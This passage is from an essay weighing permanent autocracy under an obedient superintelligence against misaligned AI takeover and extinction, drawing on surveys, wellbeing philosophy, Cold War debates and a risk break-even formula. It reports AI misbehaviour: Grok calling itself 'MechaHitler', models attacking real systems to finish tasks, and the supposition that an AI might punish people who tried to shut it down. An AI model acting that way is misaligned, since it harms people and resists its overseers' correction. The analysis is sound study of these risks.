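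Many people gave inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that we should create a hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Some may have wanted hell as a deterrent, without anyone actually suffering there.

The differences between countries are less reliable than the overall result. The analysed sample averages about 180 people per country, so a figure of 19 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The researchers used professional translators, but a phrase like "deserve unbearable pain" may still sound harsher in one language than in another. They also recruited British and American respondents through one website and the rest through another. This matters because 39 per cent of Americans on the first website were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of Americans on the second. None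 of the samples was representative of its country.

The survey questions were also very abstract. The researchers admit that people hurrying to earn money may have used them to condemn evil people, but argue that a powerful AI could make acting on a wish as easy as answering a survey, since it would ask what you wanted and then do it. That argument is good if the AI acts on the first answer. An AI that showed the ruler one of his victims and asked whether he was sure would test what he wanted much better. A reader suggested having an AI interview the punitive respondents and gently argue for mercy, to see how firmly they held their views.

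### Would a ruler share these attitudes?

Even a perfect survey of the public would be weak evidence about one ruler. Its figures would be too low for usurpers if cruel and fanatical people are more common among those who seize power, and they may be too high for a leader who rose through a party that rewards pragmatism. A ruler would also have real enemies, some of whom might have tried to kill him, while most respondents were probably thinking of murderers they had read about.

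People can also want revenge without being willing to take it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but insists that he would never want to act on it. A survey cannot easily distinguish someone like him from someone who would order the torture.

Sharing power would help if such attitudes were independent. If each potential ruler had a 20 per cent chance of wanting to create a hell, the committee described earlier, which needed five of its seven members' votes, would order one only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Fanatics who had chosen one another would be much more likely to agree.

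### Would an indifferent AI be safer?

Even if a human ruler is likelier than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful, as Davidson argued for Forethought, that does not settle which future would contain more suffering. An indifferent AI would also lack the sympathy that might make a human prevent accidental suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay tries to weigh these differences with scores that it openly calls made up. Negative scores represent suffering:

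| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | AI with human values |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and other internal processes | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and research | −80 | −60 |
| Simulations people value for their own sake | 0 | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | 0 | −15 |
| Wild nature, real or simulated | 0 | −3 |
| Strange, extreme projects | −10 | 0 |
| Creating more of the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
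| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | 0 | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

The estimated totals of extreme suffering in the two futures are too close to tell which would contain more, and the essay says its estimates have huge error bars. The largest difference comes from simulations, not sadism. People might run enormous numbers of simulated worlds for pleasure, including violent games whose monsters could be sentient, while an AI whose goal was to build factories would have no reason to run such simulations.

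The second column describes humanity in general, so an autocrat could do much better or much worse. He could ban the torture of digital minds, which would remove the sadists' −15 and much of the −100. If he were a sadist or a fanatic, the figure for deliberate cruelty could outweigh every other entry in the table. An indifferent AI therefore looks safer than a fanatic, but not clearly safer than a pragmatic ruler who would listen if his AI told him his workers were in pain.

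The comparison also assumes that a misaligned AI would be indifferent. Developers train language models on human writing, which contains much cruelty and revenge, and the models might develop cruel and vengeful motives as well as learn to describe them. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spite, sadism and a desire to punish can emerge in them. It treats a model's character as a set of traits that tend to occur together, so training that strengthens one bad trait might strengthen others, as seems to have happened when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code.

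Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic abuse and called itself "MechaHitler". But a chatbot can imitate a hateful person without having a lasting wish to hurt anyone. The models that attacked real systems in 2026 seem to have done so to complete their tasks, which is closer to indifference than to malice.

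AIs could also become vengeful without copying people. DiGiovanni suggests the pressures that made humans vengeful might act on AIs too. If developers trained AIs to compete with one another, for example, those that always retaliated might win more often because their opponents would learn not to cheat them. After a takeover, such an AI might treat the people who had tried to shut it down as cheats who deserved punishment.

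## How much a prosperous life without political freedom is worth

An autocrat who never caused extreme suffering could still deny his subjects political freedom, and the value of his world would then depend largely on how much that freedom matters. Imagine a woman named Mei who lives under a ruler with an obedient superintelligence. She is never ill, has plenty of money and works only when she wants to. She has close friends and spends her days studying the history of painting. She is not allowed to oppose the government or leave the country.

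In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is how well her life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral goodness, since giving money to charity may be right without being good for the giver. Mei's ruler might therefore wrong her without making her life go badly. The ruler might also make her life worse without her noticing.

### What Mei lacks

Hedonists think wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. In their view, the ban on opposition harms Mei only if it frustrates or frightens her, or keeps her from something she would have enjoyed. If she has no interest in politics, it may not harm her at all. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham valued pleasures by their duration and intensity. Critics reply that an oyster with faint pleasures would then have a better life than any human if it lived long enough. A ruler could use Bentham's reasoning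 to justify keeping people faintly content for a million years instead of letting them live eighty full years. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality, and that people who have experienced both kinds can tell which. Mei could not make that comparison for the pleasures of political life, because her ruler has never let her have them.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a broader objection to hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, and you would not know you were in it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), most people dislike the idea, mainly because they want to do things in the real world and not just feel as if they had. The institute asks readers to imagine they are the last person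 alive, so that duties to others don't affect their answer.

Mei's friends and paintings are real, so she is not in a machine. But her ruler could give her a fake political career. She could found a party, debate rivals whom an AI secretly controlled, and win an election that changed nothing. If people are right to refuse the machine, this career would be worth less to her than a real one, even if she enjoyed it just as much. The thought experiment does not show how much less, and some people may refuse the machine only because they prefer the life they already know.

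Desire theorists think a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows she has it. Suppose Mei writes to the government to save an old theatre and wants an official to consider her argument. An AI sends a kind reply, and nobody reads the letter. She feels satisfied, but she has not got what she wanted. But if she has no wish to protest or travel, a desire theorist will find it hard to explain how the bans harm her. The Happier Lives Institute describes a general objection to desire theories, that people want friendship because it is valuable, and not the other way round. By the same reasoning, political freedom could be good for Mei even if she did not want it.

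According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The usual list includes success, friendship, knowledge, virtue and health, and many philosophers add autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life. Mei has most of these. Her knowledge has gaps if censors hide things from her. She can be kind to her neighbours, but she cannot lawfully protest if the state mistreats them. She has some autonomy because she chooses her friends and her work, but she has no say in the laws she lives under.

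### Whether freedom is good in itself

The economist Amartya Sen thinks we should judge lives partly by what people are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. He points out that a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both eat nothing, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat. Likewise, a citizen of a democracy who finds politics boring may live exactly as Mei does, but could change her mind and join a protest. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, calls exclusion from political life "a major deprivation", even apart from the other benefits of taking part. A critic could reply that an option Mei would never use adds little to her life, but this reply is much weaker for a neighbour who longs to speak out.

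Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, objects to the ruler's power even if the ruler never uses it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he builds on Isaiah Berlin's comparison of options to doors. For Thomas Hobbes, a person was free if the door she wanted to go through was open. Berlin required every door to be open, including those she would never try. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will. He calls this freedom from domination.

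Hobbes would call Mei free if she has no wish to protest or leave. Berlin would call her politically unfree but free to study painting. Pettit would say she isn't free even to study painting, because the ruler could ban it at any time.

Pettit's central example is a Roman slave with a kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds a slave who gradually learns to keep his master in a good mood. The master interferes with him less each year, but it would be strange to say the slave is becoming freer. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in America, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". For Pettit, a free person can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Mei could do that with her neighbours but not with her ruler. Pettit's view implies that even a kind ruler wrongs his subjects by keeping such power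 over them. A misaligned AI that looked after people well would dominate them in the same way.

Some critics think domination is bad only because masters are likely to interfere. This dispute matters more with a superintelligence, which might make a ruler's good behaviour almost certain. Pettit answers that we should try to reduce a master's power over others rather than improve his character. A ruler could limit his own power by having his AI enforce published rules that he could never break or change. Pettit's followers disagree about whether that would be enough. Some think power stops being arbitrary once effective, publicly known rules control it, in which case Mei might be free. Others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves, and Mei had no say in the rules.

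Even if Pettit is right about freedom, it is only one good among several. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, slaves whose master lost some of his authority would be freer but not necessarily better off. A community could also have fixed and impartial rules for every detail of life, which would leave people little choice even though nobody dominated them. Pettit's account gives a strong reason to think Mei's ruler treats her unjustly, but a much weaker one to think her life is bad.

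### When a ruler shapes what people want

People often stop wanting what they cannot have, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. Berlin used such preferences to argue against the view that a person is free if nothing blocks what she wants, because a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Desire theories of wellbeing face a similar problem. They imply that if Mei longs to travel, her ruler could improve her life either by opening the border or by waiting for her to stop wanting to travel.

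Adapting can leave a person better off, as when a runner who injures her knee comes to love swimming. One test of an adapted preference is whether the person would keep it if she understood how she had acquired it and got the lost option back. If Mei would leave as soon as the border opened, her contentment at home is poor evidence that the ban does her no harm. Sen gives another reason for caution. People work out what they want partly by arguing with one another, so we cannot take their preferences at face value if the government forbids them to argue.

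Preferences that an AI had designed from birth could pass this test. If the ruler had Mei designed to love him and dislike travel, she would have no earlier preferences to return to. She could learn exactly what he had done, watch the border open and still be glad to stay. A hedonist would have no objection on her behalf. A desire theorist would have to call her life excellent or find a reason to disregard desires that someone else designed.

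Such a reason is hard to find, because nobody chooses their first desires. Genes, parents and advertisers shape everyone's. But parents do not control everything their children hear, and children often grow up to disagree with them. A designer who fixed all of Mei's desires would leave her no independent point of view from which to reject any of them. He would also have chosen them for his own benefit, which makes his conduct worse but not her life, since a well-meaning stranger could have given her the same desires.

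Engineered desires are a problem for theories of freedom too. A ruler who engineered all his subjects to adore him could lift every ban and still win every honest election. He could even have his AI guarantee that he would leave office if he lost. Nothing would then restrict his subjects' choices, and nobody would have the power to restrict them. Most people would still think something had gone badly wrong, but the fault lay in how he shaped the voters' desires, since the elections were honest. Pettit counts manipulating how people see their options as a restriction of their freedom, but these voters might see their options clearly. The best objection to what the ruler did is that forming one's own values is part of autonomy, and that autonomy is good for people whether or not they want it.

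### What freedom helps to prevent

Sen argues that political freedom also matters because democracy protects people when things go wrong. He observes that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India's famines ended when British rule did, and the country got through a severe drought in 1973 without one. Sen thinks the policies of the Great Leap Forward lasted for three years because no opposition party or free newspaper could challenge them. He thinks the evidence shows no clear link between democracy and economic growth in either direction.

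Democracy prevents famine because reporters let the government know that people are hungry, and elections threaten politicians who would never go hungry themselves. A superintelligent adviser could easily replace the reporters, but an obedient one could not threaten the ruler. He would need some other reason to act, though slight concern for his people would be enough once food cost him almost nothing. So although famine is the best evidence for what democracy prevents, such a ruler could prevent it without democracy more easily than most other disasters.

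Mistakes about what to aim for are harder to correct, because a ruler can ignore even an honest adviser. If he decided that everyone should live in large communal households, an obedient AI could not make him stop the way voters could.

Sen also thinks public discussion helps people discover what they need. In the Indian state of Kerala, women came to have an average of 1.7 children each, fewer than in China, where the government used coercion. Sen credits widespread literacy and debate about how large families affected young women. An AI might predict where such a debate would lead, but without the debate nobody would have changed their mind, so a ruler who acted on the prediction would be imposing small families on people who still wanted large ones. Predicting moral progress would be just as poor a substitute for it unless the ruler wanted to hear what the AI predicted and could persuade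 others to adopt those views.

### Are people without political freedom satisfied?

Comfortable people in autocracies often say their lives are going well. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, residents of the United Arab Emirates rated their lives at about 6.8 out of 10 on average, and Americans rated theirs at about 6.7. But most people in the Emirates are foreigners who chose to go there and can usually leave, whereas Mei cannot. People in Taiwan rated their lives at about 6.7 and people in China at about 5.9, but Taiwan is also much richer than China.

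Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people were happier in Swiss cantons where citizens could vote directly on more issues. The effect was smaller for foreign residents, who lived under the same policies but could not vote, which suggests that people value taking part as well as the results. Later researchers found that the effect largely disappeared once they accounted for language differences between cantons. Even if the effect is real, it shows only what extra voting rights add to the happiness of people who are already free.

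The most relevant surveys are from China, though they mostly measure opinions of the government, not of people's own lives. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86.1 to 93.1 per cent, and satisfaction with township governments from 43.6 to 70.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that opinions respond mainly to real changes in living standards. In 2003 about half the respondents said they were dissatisfied with their township government, so people were willing to criticise at least some officials, though criticising the national leadership is riskier.

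To reduce that risk, researchers use list experiments. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which interviewers asked some people how many of four groups they trusted: doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. They asked other people the same question with county officials added as a fifth group. Nobody had to say which groups they trusted. If the first set of people trusted 2.50 groups on average and the second trusted 2.73, about 23 per cent of people must trust county officials.

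Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reviews several studies of this kind. In the best known, Carter, Carter and Schick surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. The June results for direct questions are in the first three rows here:

| Opinion | Study | Asked directly | Asked indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | Carter, Carter and Schick | 94% | 65–70% |
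| The government works for the people | Carter, Carter and Schick | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | Carter, Carter and Schick | 86% | just over 50% |
| Trusts county officials | Li and colleagues | 38% | 23% |

Answers about fear followed the same pattern. Among people who told Carter, Carter and Schick directly that they would not protest, only 8 per cent gave fear as the reason. When asked indirectly, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents said fear of repression kept them from protesting.

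Even the indirect figures may be too high, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list experiment either. But list experiments are imprecise, and some find much smaller gaps between direct and indirect answers. Hickel's *Support for government in China* cites one that lowered the estimate of trust in the national government by only 4 percentage points, and several later ones that put support for national leaders or the central government between 62 and 77 per cent. Li and colleagues compare two separate surveys with differently worded questions, which may account for part of the gap they found. Most Chinese people probably support their government, but by a much smaller margin than they report when asked directly.

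Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that people support the government because it provides better services. People with health insurance or a pension were more likely to say they trusted county officials when asked directly, but the link disappeared in the list experiment. Some of the gratitude for better services recorded in earlier surveys may therefore have been politeness or caution.

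The surveys are least reliable for the people with the most to fear. Carter, Carter and Schick found that members of ethnic minorities expressed more support for Xi than the Han majority did when asked directly, but their support was about 20 points lower than Han support when asked indirectly. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs. He also describes a study in which about 42 per cent of respondents opposed the present system, but around half of them also rejected multi-party democracy.

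People may lose something without political freedom even if they sincerely support their government. In *Political Trust in China*, the political scientist Lianjiang Li (2025) describes trust in the Chinese government as closer to a hope than an expectation, because citizens cannot withdraw it at an election. Satisfaction can also rest on a mistake. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* gives the example of a woman who is happy only because she wrongly believes her husband adores her. Some philosophers would say she is happy but lacks wellbeing, and they could say the same of a citizen who is content because censors have hidden a disaster from her.

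Surveying people about their lives rather than about their rulers would avoid some of these problems, but not the problem of engineered desires. The Happier Lives Institute argues that theories based on life satisfaction are a kind of desire theory, since life satisfaction depends on whether a person's life as a whole matches what she wants. A ruler who could design those wants could get perfect survey results without changing anything else.

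### Worth living, but how good?

A life is worth living if it is better for the person than no life at all. A life can meet this standard and still be far from good. A life of permanent agony would not meet it, but Mei's easily does if hedonism is true, and her life may then be nearly as good as a free person's.

Desire theorists would probably agree that Mei's life is worth living, unless her wish to protest or leave was so strong that it outweighed everything she had. But if the ruler had designed nearly all of her desires, theorists who disregard engineered desires would have to accept the awkward conclusion that her happy life is barely better than no life at all, because fulfilling those desires would count for almost nothing.

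Neither Sen's view nor Pettit's implies that people without political freedom would be better off not existing. Sen says they lack something important, and Pettit says somebody has power over them that nobody should have. Most people in today's autocracies want to go on living, and many choose to have children. This is some evidence that they find life worthwhile, though people fear death even when their lives are bad.

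For objective list theories, the answer depends on how the goods combine. Suppose Mei has as much health, friendship, knowledge and success as anyone, but only a fifth as much autonomy as a free person, so that A = 0.2. If each of the five goods adds up to 20 points, her life is worth

80 + 20A = 84.

But autonomy might instead determine how much the other goods are worth, because a career means less if somebody else arranged it. Her life is then worth

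100A = 20.

A prosperous life without political freedom is worth living in both cases, but it is almost as good as a free life in one and much worse in the other. The second formula cannot be right for every good, because it gives a value of zero to anyone with no autonomy, however healthy and loved. Babies have almost no autonomy, and their lives can still go well. Autonomy may matter a lot to the value of a career but very little to the value of being free from pain.

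Mei's life would be worse than no life only if it contained something bad enough to outweigh everything good in it, such as constant terror of the police or grief for friends they had taken away. A ruler could cause these harms, but they would be in addition to the loss of political freedom.

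## Ranking extinction, AI rule and permanent autocracy

During the Cold War, some serious people preferred human extinction in a nuclear war to Soviet rule over the whole world. Their slogan was "better dead than red", and their opponents' was "better red than dead". Preferring extinction may seem perverse if most lives under an autocrat would be worth living.

### The Cold War dispute

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took both sides at different times. According to *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984), he wrote in October 1945 that he would prefer atomic war to universal rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. For the next three years he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He reasoned that a short war while only one side had the bomb would be less bad than a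 far larger war later. But he was wrong about the facts, since the United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a practice raid on an American city in 1948, no American bomber completed its mission as planned.

By 1961 both sides had hydrogen bombs, and Russell thought a war might kill everyone. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he answered anti-communists who quoted the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's "Give me liberty, or give me death". He argued that Henry's death might have helped other Americans to become free, but the death of the whole species would leave nobody to enjoy freedom. People had reformed or overthrown the dreadful tyrannies of the past, and Russell thought they could do the same to communism even if it was as bad as its worst enemies believed. He also asked what right the opponents of communism had to kill people in India and Africa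 who wished only to be left alone. Russell may have thought tyranny was as bad as he had before, but the alternative to it had become much worse.

Others preferred extinction to communist rule. Bertrand Russell recalls in his autobiography (quoted in Matsushita's *Bertrand Russell Quotes*) his horror when Eleanor Roosevelt said in a television discussion that she would rather see the human race destroyed than have it succumb to communism. Christianity Today called the preference for Soviet domination "an all-time low for moral expediency".

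The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962), writing in the symposium *The Cold War and the West*, rejected the choice between Communist rule and nuclear death. The balance of terror had so far kept the West free and alive, and he thought it could last until both sides agreed to disarm under inspection. A West that disarmed alone might end up "both Red and Dead". If fear of a nuclear holocaust justified surrender, Hook wrote, the people who died resisting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight evils that the living now found tolerable. Most of them had expected others to survive, but Hook doubted that they would have fought for survivors who meant to capitulate.

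This shows that soldiers want more than survival for the people they protect, but not that they would rather have nobody left to protect. Worldview's *To the Summit-Reluctantly* reports the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's remark that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself, but cannot make that choice for the whole human race.

Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who had lived under the Nazis, was less sure that survival must come first. In his 1958 book on the atom bomb, he wrote that the bomb threatened human life and that totalitarian rule threatened the life worth living. He concluded that people could be justified in risking the existence of mankind for freedom, but he hoped they would never have to. Bousquet (2024) explains in *Nuclear existentialism* that Jaspers thought an enlightened fear of the bomb might change people enough to free them from the danger.

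### Trading one risk for another

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, put the argument in terms of probabilities because no government ever had to choose between certain war and certain surrender. If nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination, he argued, a policy that makes war less likely can be better even if it makes domination more likely, provided that the chance of domination does not rise by much more than the chance of war falls. He concluded that the United States would do better by giving up its nuclear weapons than by continuing its existing policy. He allowed that a third policy, such as keeping only enough weapons to deter a nuclear attack, might be better still.

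McMahan also appealed to liberty in replying to people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule. They could still choose death if the Soviets won, whereas a nuclear war would take the choice away from people who preferred to live. So anyone who values liberty has a reason to prefer a Soviet victory to a nuclear war. This argument would be weaker if the ruler had a superintelligence, because he could use it to keep people alive against their will.

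Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, agreed that nuclear war would be the worse disaster but defended deterrence. McMahan quotes his Disaster Avoidance Principle, which is meant for people who can say which disaster is worse and which is more likely but have no reliable numbers for either. According to the principle, they should choose the policy with the lowest total chance of disaster. Kavka thought deterrence met this standard because it was less likely to lead to war than disarmament was to lead to Soviet domination.

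McMahan replied that Kavka had compared only half of the risks. Suppose deterrence brings a 4 per cent chance of war and a 3 per cent chance of domination, 7 per cent in total. If disarmament brings a 1 per cent chance of war and a 5 per cent chance of domination, its total is 6 per cent, and Kavka's principle favours disarming. If the chance of domination is instead 8 per cent, the total is 9 per cent, and the principle favours deterrence. The four risks rank in the same order in both cases, so knowing only which disasters are more likely is not enough to choose between the policies.

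Anyone who wants to race an autocracy to superintelligence, or to slow down and risk losing, faces a choice of this kind. The figures are at least as uncertain as they were for nuclear war. There may be policies that Kavka and McMahan would both accept. For example, better security could preserve an AI company's lead by stopping a rival from stealing its models, without requiring the company to work faster.

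### Where the Cold War comparison fails

Soviet rule proved temporary, and Poland held partly free elections in 1989, some 45 years after the Red Army arrived. If somebody had destroyed the world in 1961 to save it from communism, the Poles who voted in that election would have died or never been born. McMahan thought it more important that future generations exist than that they escape Soviet domination, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever".

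An autocrat with an obedient superintelligence might remove that hope. In the earlier million-year example, a tyranny with a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year barely lowered the value of the future, so it was worth accepting hardly any extra risk of extinction to avoid it. When the yearly chance was 1 in a billion, the tyranny lasted for almost the whole future. Russell's argument is therefore strong when the tyranny would be long but temporary, but it has little bearing on a permanent one.

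Hook and Jaspers both saw how much people under a dictatorship depend on free countries elsewhere. Hook pointed out that people who resisted Hitler had help from countries that were still free or hostile to him. He argued that a communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* quotes an earlier passage in which Jaspers imagines a dictatorship conquering the English-speaking world from within. After that, he wrote, "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". He still believed that nobody could enslave mankind forever, but called this a very distant comfort. Schelkshorn (2026), in *In the Shadow of Modern Colonialism*, discusses Jaspers's later view that the world faced a struggle between a world empire and a world order based on rights.

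Misaligned AI may also offer less hope of recovery than nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as Hook insisted, and they might rebuild over thousands of years. A misaligned superintelligence would still exist after its victory and could prevent people from recovering. If the misaligned-AI and autocratic futures are both permanent, the possibility of recovery no longer favours either, and the ranking depends on what each one contains.

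### Why extinction would be so bad

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument about how bad extinction would be. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war that leaves 1 per cent alive. Parfit thought the difference between that war and extinction was very much larger. The Earth would remain habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation was only a few thousand years old, so the surviving 1 per cent could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who would ever live.

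Parfit thought two kinds of people would agree with him. Some care about the total happiness of all the lives that extinction would prevent. Others care about achievements in science, art and morality, most of which may still lie ahead. A comfortable permanent autocracy could preserve nearly all of the happiness, but it might prevent much of the achievement if it punished new moral ideas.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one example. Another is what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. People might all want to escape it but be unable to co-operate to do so, a small group might force it on everyone else, or people might want it, as citizens would if a ruler had designed them to love him.

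Ord's definition of existential catastrophe puts some autocracies in the same category as extinction, but it does not imply that they are equally bad. An autocracy with 5 per cent of the value of a free future has lost nearly all of humanity's potential, but it may still contain trillions of people who are glad to be alive. One that kept 80 per cent would probably not count as an existential catastrophe, however unjust it was. A terrible regime that people were likely to overthrow within a few centuries would not count either, because it would leave humanity's potential intact.

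### How the ranking depends on ethics

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up the wellbeing in every life. In their view, an autocracy full of lives worth living is far better than an empty universe, but it can still be a disaster compared with what was possible. Suppose an autocracy lasts a billion years and ten billion people live in each century, or about 10¹⁷ people in all. Suppose also that a free civilisation would have settled enough planets for 10²⁰ equally happy people. If extinction is worth 0 and the free future is worth 100, the autocracy is worth 0.1. Misaligned AIs that filled the galaxy with happy digital minds could easily create more value than that.

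Someone can reach a similar ranking without believing that adding happy people always makes the world better. Taken to its limit, that belief implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. McMahan suggests that quality of life and number of people are separate values, and that once quality falls below some point, no increase in numbers can make up for a further fall. On this view, a larger population could not make up for misery under an autocrat, although a small, contented population under one might still be much better than extinction.

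People with person-affecting views think that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, extinction is terrible for the eight billion people now alive, but not for people who will never exist. If those alive today would otherwise live for another forty years on average, killing them would take away 320 billion years of life. Even a harsh autocracy would leave them most of those years, so it would usually be the better outcome.

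On this view, it hardly matters whether the autocracy is permanent. McMahan explains why with an argument from Parfit. Soviet rule would have changed whom people married and when they had children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If these people had lives worth living, Soviet rule would not have been worse for them. The same is true of an autocrat who rules for a million years. His distant subjects could complain that he treated them unjustly, but not that they would have been better off if he had never come to power.

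McMahan thinks the following case refutes the person-affecting view. Suppose a government can make its citizens slightly richer with a policy that will greatly lower the quality of life in a few centuries. The policy will also change who is born, so it will be worse for nobody who ever lives, but adopting it seems clearly wrong. McMahan adds that if creating a miserable person harms that person, creating a happy person must benefit them, and that we have some reason to benefit people.

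Many people resist that last step because they think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. On this view, an autocracy becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because miserable lives count against it and happy ones don't count in its favour. If ten billion people live in each century and 1 per cent of them are miserable, there will have been eight billion miserable lives after 8,000 years, as many as extinction would kill today.

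Suffering-focused views go further and give the prevention of extreme suffering priority over most other goods. An empty universe contains no suffering, so extinction may be one of the better outcomes on the list. The choice between an autocrat and a misaligned AI depends on which is more likely to torment minds on a large scale, and how well everyone else lives hardly matters. Even a free future could be worse than extinction if some of its citizens tortured digital minds. People who accept this ranking can still think it would be wrong to cause extinction, because they can also believe that killing is wrong.

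Hook's appeal to the dead of the Second World War fits better with an ethics of duty, which may forbid a person to submit to a tyrant even if submitting would lead to a better outcome. That duty governs how she should respond to his threats, but it doesn't settle whether a world he rules is better or worse than a world without people. An ethics of duty also gives her much more authority over her own life than over the lives of others. As McMahan observes, a soldier might risk her life for her country only because she expects it to survive her, so we cannot infer that everyone should risk the lives of all. An AI company that hurries to beat an autocrat is taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who have not agreed to it.

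Others give special weight to the survival of humanity. McMahan supports this view with a thought experiment in which people could settle another planet and double the number of future lives. Failing to do so would prevent as many happy lives as extinction would, but most of us think extinction is far worse. He explains this partly by the value of a culture that continues to develop, and partly by how much of our own work would lose its point if nobody came after us. Someone who agrees may prefer a human autocracy to a galaxy of happy AIs. But if the ruler gradually replaced his subjects with copies of himself, he might preserve only his own mind and not humanity.

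### The break-even rule

These views assign different values to the outcomes, and a simple rule shows how much those values matter when a policy makes one disaster less likely and another more likely. Let F be the value of a future in which AI is aligned and people are free, A the value of the autocrat's future and M the value of a misaligned takeover. If a is the chance of the autocrat's future and m the chance of a misaligned takeover, the expected value is

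(1 − a − m)F + aA + mM.

Suppose that developing AI faster reduces a by q but increases m by p. The change in expected value is

q(F − A) − p(F − M).

The policy is therefore worthwhile only if q(F − A) is greater than p(F − M), and the largest increase in the chance of a misaligned takeover that anyone should accept is

p = q × (F − A) / (F − M).

With F at 100, the limits are:

| Value of the autocrat's future (A) | Largest acceptable p if M = 0 | Largest acceptable p if M = 10 |
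|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2q | 0.22q |
| 10 | 0.9q | q |
| −50 | 1.5q | 1.67q |

If racing would reduce the chance of a permanent autocracy by 10 percentage points and a misaligned takeover is worth 0, someone who values the autocrat's world at 80 should accept at most 2 extra percentage points of takeover risk. The limit is 9 points for someone who values that world at 10, and 15 for someone who values it at −50. Valuing a takeover at 10 instead of 0 raises each limit by about a ninth.

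People who agree that extinction is worse than autocracy can therefore disagree sharply about policy. None of them would add a full point of takeover risk to remove one point of autocracy risk, but the most they would accept could be anything from almost nothing to almost a full point. The total utilitarian who values the autocrat's world at 0.1 would accept 0.999q, even though he thinks that world would contain 10¹⁷ more happy lives than extinction would. We can infer only whether a person's limit is above or below q from how they rank A and M.

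Kavka's principle counts only the total chance of disaster, so its limit is exactly q. It therefore leads to the same choices as assuming that A and M are equal, which is reasonable for someone who has no idea how far apart they are. McMahan's rule is more cautious than it needed to be. It requires that the increase in domination risk not be significantly greater than the reduction in war risk, but if nuclear war is worth 0 and Soviet domination 80, it would make sense to accept up to 5 percentage points of domination risk to remove one percentage point of war risk.

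F may also be lower than it looks, because a democracy that builds an obedient superintelligence might not stay democratic. If the autocrat's world is better than an AI takeover, a lower F reduces the acceptable risk, so anyone who doubts that the winners of a race would remain free has less reason to race.

### When a small chance of horror decides the matter

The values in the rule are averages, and a rare but terrible outcome can dominate an average. Suppose that the autocrat's world is worth 80 unless he turns out to be a vengeful fanatic, in which case it is worth −10,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance of that, A is

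0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −20.8.

The limit rises from 0.2q to about 1.2q, although there is still a 99 per cent chance that people will live well under his rule.

If there is a 1 per cent chance of the same horror under a misaligned AI that is otherwise worth 0, M falls to −100. The limit is then about 0.6q if both futures carry this risk, and 0.1q if only the AI's does. As the horror gets worse, its share of each average grows until almost nothing else matters. The limit then approaches

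q × (chance of horror under the autocrat) / (chance of horror under the AI),

and it makes little difference whether ordinary life under the autocrat is worth 80 or 10. These formulas assume that the free future carries no such risk. If it does, a policy that makes the free future more likely can also make horror more likely.

A person who distrusts such small probabilities cannot avoid the problem by leaving horrors out, because that assumes their chance is zero in both futures. Including them changes the average outcome but has little effect on the typical one. She might still say that the autocrat's world would probably be better than extinction, but that she would not gamble on it.

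### Where published verdicts fall

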